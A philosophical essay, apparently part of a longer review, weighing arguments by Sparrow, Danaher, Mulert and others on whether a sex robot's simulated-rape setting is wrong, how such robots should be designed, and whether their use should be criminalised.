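Evidence could settle this, but Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, found no empirical studies of how people used sex robots or what effect this had, so he turned to research on pornography. Many studies found that people who used pornography were slightly more likely to have disturbing attitudes towards women and to be sexually aggressive. Others found that users had more progressive attitudes, or suggested that aggressive men may watch more pornography. According to Danaher, nearly every researcher in the field complains about the quality of the evidence. His earlier article on criminalisation also cites studies in which pornography's effect depended on a man's personality or his existing attitude to sexual aggression.

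In 2025, Mulert still described the evidence for a link between these robots and real sexual violence as inconclusive at best. She cites Sparrow's article and Danaher's article on criminalisation in support, but neither contains a study of people who use such robots.

There is a little evidence that interacting with robots can change how people treat each other. *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (Peeters and Haselager, 2019) describes two experiments from Nicholas Christakis's laboratory. In one, people worked on an online task in groups that secretly included software agents, which sometimes made mistakes. Those who dealt directly with the agents became more flexible in finding solutions that helped the group. In the other, robots made mistakes and apologised for them, and the people working with them talked and laughed together more. Both effects appeared during a shared task, and they don't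 show whether a man who overrides a robot's refusals will treat his girlfriend differently.

To find out whether rape options cause or prevent rapes, researchers would have to follow men who use one over time and compare them with similar men who don't, because men who choose the option may already differ from other men. None of these writers cites such a study, and without that evidence both claims are guesses.

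### Disrespect and social meaning

Sparrow thinks the rape option endorses rape whether or not it causes any, just as an advertisement endorses a product even if nobody buys it. He describes the user's relation to real rape as something like complicity.

Defenders of fantasy reply that representations belong inside a "magic circle", where ordinary moral judgements don't apply. A novelist who imagines a murder hasn't approved of one. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because art would be almost impossible if every imagined act counted as a real commitment. But people do condemn racist representations, and he sees no good reason to treat sexist ones differently.

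Danaher had developed a similar argument in 2014, using Stephanie Patridge's work on video games. In *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game, the player steers a naked General Custer towards a Native American woman tied to a stake and has him rape her. Patridge holds that some images have an *incorrigible social meaning*, one that nobody can reasonably deny given their society's history. A player who enjoys *Custer's Revenge* and says it is only a few pixels either wants the real thing or is insensitive to that history.

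Danaher thinks this applies even more strongly to a robot, because the user acts with his own body and not through a character on a screen. He cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, although they knew it was fake. From this he infers that a man who enjoys raping a robot either lacks a normal moral reluctance or has learned to suppress it. But suppressing such a reluctance isn't always a fault. Medical students have to do it to dissect a corpse, and we don't think less of them, so the argument has to rely on what the man enjoys and why.

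By 2017 Danaher had become more doubtful about symbolism. He noticed that many critics of sex robots claim both that the robots represent troubling sexual norms and that this will have bad consequences. He largely accepts the first claim, but argues that the symbolism isn't permanent. Designers could remove it, for instance by building a robot that gives clear signals of consent and sometimes says no. A society could also reform it. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, a husband pays his wife after sex as a sign of respect, which would be an insult in many other places. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to honour their dead by eating them. When this turned out to be spreading a brain disease, they had a strong reason to change what counted as respect. Danaher concludes that a symbol's consequences should decide whether people keep its meaning.

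This does little to defend a rape option. Removing the troubling symbolism would mean removing the option itself, and Danaher allows that the law could ban it. Reforming the meaning would also be difficult. Money can stand for respect in one society and contempt in another because a payment doesn't look like either. A robot that struggles and cries out looks like a woman being raped, and a new convention would do little to change that resemblance. It might change what people express by enjoying the scene. Audiences enjoy killings in films without showing contempt for murder victims, and a society that had nearly eliminated rape might come to see the rape option that way. We don't live in that society, so the charge of disrespect still stands, although it depends partly on circumstances that could change.

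### Can a robot make someone worse, or better?

Sparrow's last ground comes from *virtue ethics*, the approach to morality that starts from character and asks what sort of person would act, think or feel in a certain way. A person's desires are part of his character whether or not he acts on them, so a man who regularly takes pleasure in pretended rape shows that he is sexist and cruel, even if he never hurts a woman. The argument applies much less to someone who tries the setting once and is disgusted, because character shows in what a person tends to do.

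Sparrow notes that patting a robot dog doesn't make anyone kind, so it seems odd that raping a robot should make anyone cruel. He suggests that virtue may require action while vice can consist partly in feeling, but he leaves the question open. An example supports his suggestion. A man who is delighted by a rumour that his rival's house has burned down is spiteful even if the rumour is false, but a man doesn't become generous by being delighted that somebody else has fed a beggar.

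Peeters and Haselager doubt that vice and virtue differ in this way. If a robot can train people in bad habits, they argue, it may be able to train them in good ones. They propose a "consent-module" that would make the robot discuss with its user what is going to happen, and sometimes refuse and end the encounter. They want it to teach compassion, which they define as caring about another person without losing sight of one's own needs. The robot would learn its responses from recordings of compassionate people. Psychiatrists and sexologists would supervise the first trials, with patients with narcissistic personality disorder who are already in therapy. If the trials went well, therapists could extend the method to other groups, and teachers might use it in sex education.

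Peeters and Haselager propose this but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that a narcissistic patient might only become better at manipulating people. Another worry is that learning about consent isn't much like learning to fly in a simulator. A simulator's controls work like a real aircraft's, but the patient has to learn that another person's wishes limit what he may do, and the robot has no wishes. He could learn to wait for its signal, as a driver learns to wait for a green light, without learning compassion. Even so, that habit might prevent some misunderstandings between people.

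Peeters and Haselager also object that Sparrow's argument would condemn consenting couples who act out a rape. They think such play isn't necessarily wrong. They say the danger is that it could become a habit outside the agreed setting, and that partners can guard against this by talking to each other throughout. The objection is a good one, because these couples also enjoy a scene that represents the rape of a woman.

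### The case for leaving him alone

A more permissive critic would say we should stop looking for a wrong. The man is at home with a machine he owns. He injures and deceives nobody, and it is hard to name anyone who could complain. The critic may find his tastes repellent, but people aren't obliged to have nice fantasies. Danaher cites a study of 92 men in which over 40% had fantasised about rape, and probably very few of them ever raped anyone. If the fantasy is not wrong while it stays in a man's head, the critic will ask why it becomes wrong when he acts it out with a robot.

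Garry Young, whose argument Mulert reports, distinguishes two ways of enjoying simulated rape. One man wants what the simulation represents and uses the simulation as a substitute, while another enjoys it as fiction, perhaps for the thrill of breaking a taboo. Young argues that what the simulation represents doesn't make the second man's enjoyment immoral, though it may be wrong for other reasons, such as being antisocial.

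The permissive critic can also appeal to the "gamer's dilemma", which the philosopher Morgan Luck set out in 2009. Hardly anyone minds virtual murder in games, yet most people object to virtual child abuse, and Luck argues that the usual reasons for treating them differently don't work. A critic of the rape option must similarly explain why simulated rape is objectionable if simulated murder is not. Danaher, following Patridge, answers that most murders in games don't make fun of an oppressed group. A game about lynching does, and people would rightly object to it. This answer seems to work for the rape option too, since many societies have a long history of excusing rape and disbelieving the women who report it.

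Permissive critics are right to protect people from being judged by their fantasies, and to demand evidence from anyone who claims that the robot makes its owner dangerous. But they are wrong if they assume that only an act with a victim can be criticized. A man who celebrates a massacre alone in his kitchen harms no one, but few people would say that his celebration was fine. Permissive critics can answer that we dislike the man and have no separate objection to the act. This is a fair reply to Sparrow's argument, which is mainly about the user's character. To answer it, someone would have to show that the act itself is wrong.

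### Role-play between people

Mulert tries to show this by comparing the rape option with consensual non-consent, the agreed role-play that the developers of *No Mercy* compared their game to. Many people find the role-play less troubling, even though everyone who is able to consent does so in both cases.

Mulert begins with the philosopher Tillson's view that simulating a wrong is itself a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but may be outweighed. On this view, the simulation is wrong because it disrespects the people whose suffering it represents. This applies to a couple's role-play as much as to the use of a robot, so she has to explain how the couple can avoid the objection.

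A man and a woman planning such a scene first discuss what each wants and what neither would tolerate, and they choose a safe word. During the scene she can say "no" without stopping it, but the safe word stops it at once. Afterwards they take care of each other. If he ignores the safe word, he is no longer pretending and is committing sexual assault.

The couple pretend that he is violating her sexual autonomy, but they can do so only because he actually respects it. Mulert calls this *contextual negation by moral opposition*. The context affirms the value that the pretended act would violate. This makes the scene an exercise of that value and cancels the wrong. She thinks the same may happen when pupils act out bullying in an anti-bullying workshop.

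The context has to affirm the right value for the right person. Suppose the woman plays a real rape victim whose case was in the news. The couple's agreement shows respect for the two of them but not for the victim, so Mulert thinks the scene is wrong however carefully they negotiate it.

She defends only the best practice, and admits that reality can be worse. Partners misunderstand each other, and abusers may use role-play as a cover. In one survey of 1,440 American students, the 10% who had tried consensual non-consent were more likely than the rest to have recently experienced violence from a partner. Another study found that people who practise BDSM, the wider group of activities involving domination or pain, believed fewer myths about rape than students and online workers did. This is encouraging, but the practice may not be the cause, because people with better attitudes may be more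 likely to join a community that insists on consent.

With a robot, there is nobody else whose autonomy the context could affirm. A robot could imitate the negotiation, but the user would only be simulating respect. Mulert discusses the objection that if pretending to violate a woman is real disrespect, pretending to ask for her consent should be real respect. Drawing on Darwall, she answers that respect means recognising another being who can make claims on you, so it requires such a being. Disrespect can be one-sided. Someone who burns a pride flag alone in his room expresses contempt for gay people, but if he raises one there, he hasn't treated anybody with respect.

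Mulert concludes that role-play can be permissible but using a rape option never is. She also accepts the surprising implication that simulating a wrong on a machine may often be worse than simulating it with a person.

The argument explains the difference between the couple and the robot's owner well, but it doesn't establish "never". Even if nothing cancels a *pro tanto* wrong, something could outweigh it, and Mulert doesn't show that nothing could. The argument also applies well beyond sex robots. A teenager who shoots soldiers in a single-player game has no partner to respect either, so by the same reasoning he disrespects the people who die in real wars. Mulert could say that this disrespect is slight and that the fun of the game outweighs it. She would then have to explain why the robot's owner can't say the same, and for that she would probably need Patridge's point about history.

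### The man on the desert island

Mulert uses her example of the man alone on a desert island to separate the act from its effects, and she expects many people to think he still acts wrongly. The table shows what each account implies about him.

| Account | Does the man on the island act wrongly? |
|---|---|
| Sparrow on consequences | No, because he never meets a woman he could harm |
| Sparrow on disrespect | Yes, if it is enough that other people would see the scene as rape if they knew of it |
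| Sparrow on character | Yes, if he makes a habit of enjoying it |
| Danaher in 2014 | Yes, because he wants real rape or is insensitive to what the scene means |
| Danaher in 2017 | Probably not, unless he harms himself, because consequences decide |
| Peeters and Haselager | Not clearly, because they mainly worry about habits that spread to other people |
| The permissive view | No, because there is no victim |
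| Mulert | Yes, because he disrespects women and nothing cancels this |
| The violation claim | Only if his robot is a partner that can be violated, which a robot with a recording is not |

The example works partly because the man grew up somewhere else. He knows what rape is, and the robot's protest excites him because he knows what it would mean coming from a woman. If he had been born on the island and had never heard of women, the robot's cries would just be noises to him, and it would be hard to say that he was disrespecting anyone. So even the accounts that don't depend on consequences need some connection between the user and real women.

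### What manufacturers should build

Sparrow focuses more on the people who make these robots than on those who use them. He argues that designing a rape option expresses contempt for women more strongly than using it does, even if no customer ever turns it on, because a man might use it on impulse, while designing it takes a team of engineers, a budget and months of thought. Engineers who never intended a rape option are also open to some criticism. If their robot can refuse sex for some other reason, they should expect some customers to ignore the refusal for fun.

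Removing the robot's ability to refuse doesn't solve the problem. A robot that always agrees represents a woman who never says no, and people use the idea that women are always available to excuse rape. Sparrow therefore thinks there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman, because a robot that can refuse invites its owner to rape it and one that can't refuse misrepresents women. He suggests building robots that look like machines instead, so that sex with one would represent sex with a machine. This would suit people attracted to robots, but probably not most current customers.

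In *Automating Sexual Injustice* (April 2026), Bhardwaj suggests another solution. She wants female sex robots to have "non-negotiable refusal states", so that they would not act out non-consensual scenes and no command could override their "no". Inspectors could test for this and would count any way to override a simulated refusal as a design failure. Bhardwaj expects manufacturers to resist because they have a commercial reason to give customers what they ask for, and she thinks the rule would need legal support.

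Her rule would get rid of the rape option as a product. Whether it escapes Sparrow's dilemma depends on what happens after the robot says no. Peeters and Haselager mention a complete shutdown as one possibility. But a robot that has shut down still has a woman's shape, and a man who carries on is acting out sex with an unconscious woman. Danaher opens his chapter with a similar scene from the television series *Humans*. Teenage boys at a party switch off a robot and plan to have sex with it, until a girl asks whether they would knock out a real woman and do the same. So the robot would also have to lock itself against penetration. A determined owner could still break the lock, though he could no longer claim to be using the product as its makers intended.

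### Should it be a crime?

Danaher argued in 2014 that there is a case for making robotic rape a crime even if it affects no one else. He begins with the easy example of attempts at impossible crimes, which English law can punish. The courts convicted a man who was carrying harmless powder that he believed was an illegal drug. Similarly, a man who has sex with a robot believing it is a woman who doesn't consent has shown that he is willing to commit rape.

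Ordinary users know that they have a robot, so Danaher needs a different argument for them:

1. The criminal law may properly deal with some wrongful conduct even if it harms nobody else.
2. Robotic rape is wrongful conduct of this kind.
3. So the criminal law may properly deal with robotic rape.

He supports the first premise with two theories of criminal law. Steven Wall holds that the law may protect people's moral character, because a person can't live well without self-respect, which depends on character. Antony Duff holds that the law may condemn public wrongs, meaning those that a community has good reason to respond to together. Patridge's argument supplies the second premise, since the user reveals a bad character and ignores a wrong that his society should take seriously.

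Danaher doesn't defend Wall's or Duff's theory, and he says he has a lot of sympathy for the liberal view that the law should deal only with harm to others, the risk of harm and perhaps offence. So his conclusion is conditional. Someone who holds the liberal view can accept everything he says about the user's character and still oppose a ban, just as we don't want the police to read people's diaries even though diaries can reveal bad character.

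Enforcement would also be a problem, because the police would have to find out what people do in their bedrooms. Danaher's better suggestion is to prosecute manufacturers and sellers instead. He also suggests that people may already be used to surveillance, which is less reassuring.

He accepts that evidence could change his conclusion. If rape options reduced the number of real rapes, that would outweigh the case for a ban, since real rapes are much worse. If the evidence stayed unclear, he thinks there would still be a weak reason to ban rape options. He follows Leslie Green, who argues that the law can help correct a society's poor attitudes to consent, and that laws other than rape law can also do this.

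Danaher's 2017 chapter weakens the case for a ban, because he now gives more weight to a symbol's consequences than to its present meaning. He recommends, following the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that companies introduce sex robots as a social experiment under rules like those for medical trials. They would release the robots gradually, watch for harm and stop if they found it. This is sensible for sex robots in general but less attractive for a rape option, because women would carry much of the risk without having agreed to it. Danaher admits that it is unclear how anyone could withdraw from the experiment, as a patient can from a drug trial.

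### What a victim would add

If the violation claim were true, the robot would have a complaint of its own. Its owner would have to stop for the robot's sake, and would owe it an apology and amends. Danaher says the case for criminalisation would also be much more straightforward if robots had moral status, because the law would then be protecting someone.

The argument about outlets also changes if the robot is a victim. Suppose rape options did prevent some rapes. If the robot is a thing, a government could reasonably tolerate an insulting product to protect women. If the robot is a victim, the government would be letting men rape robots so that they left women alone, which would be horrible even if it worked.

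On the rival accounts, women still have a complaint. It is clearest against a manufacturer that advertises a rape option, because the company is addressing the public and could apologise to women and withdraw the product. The complaint against a private user is harder to describe. A woman who has survived rape might learn that her neighbour owns such a robot and feel insulted, with good reason. But his act wasn't directed at her in particular, and it isn't obvious what he could do for her beyond giving up the robot. In the case of the man on the island, women don't have even this complaint, since no woman ever finds out.

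The act is also less serious on these accounts. Contempt for women and pleasure in cruelty are bad, but they aren't as bad as raping someone. To some people, though, the scene will seem almost as terrible as a rape. These accounts can't justify that judgement of the act, but they can explain why people make it. The scene looks like a rape, and experiments suggest that people attribute more of a mind to a robot when they see someone harm it. People may also be judging the man, as they might judge the poacher who shot at a scarecrow. But the owner of a sex robot usually knows that nobody is there, which counts in his favour unless he wishes that somebody were.

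It is harder to find a wrong that only the violation claim explains. Damiano and Dumouchel wanted to say what is especially bad about the rape option, and to answer people who say that a fake rape hurts nobody. Sparrow and Mulert can do both without the violation claim. They can also criticise the man whose robot only plays a recording, and the players of *No Mercy*, which has no robot.
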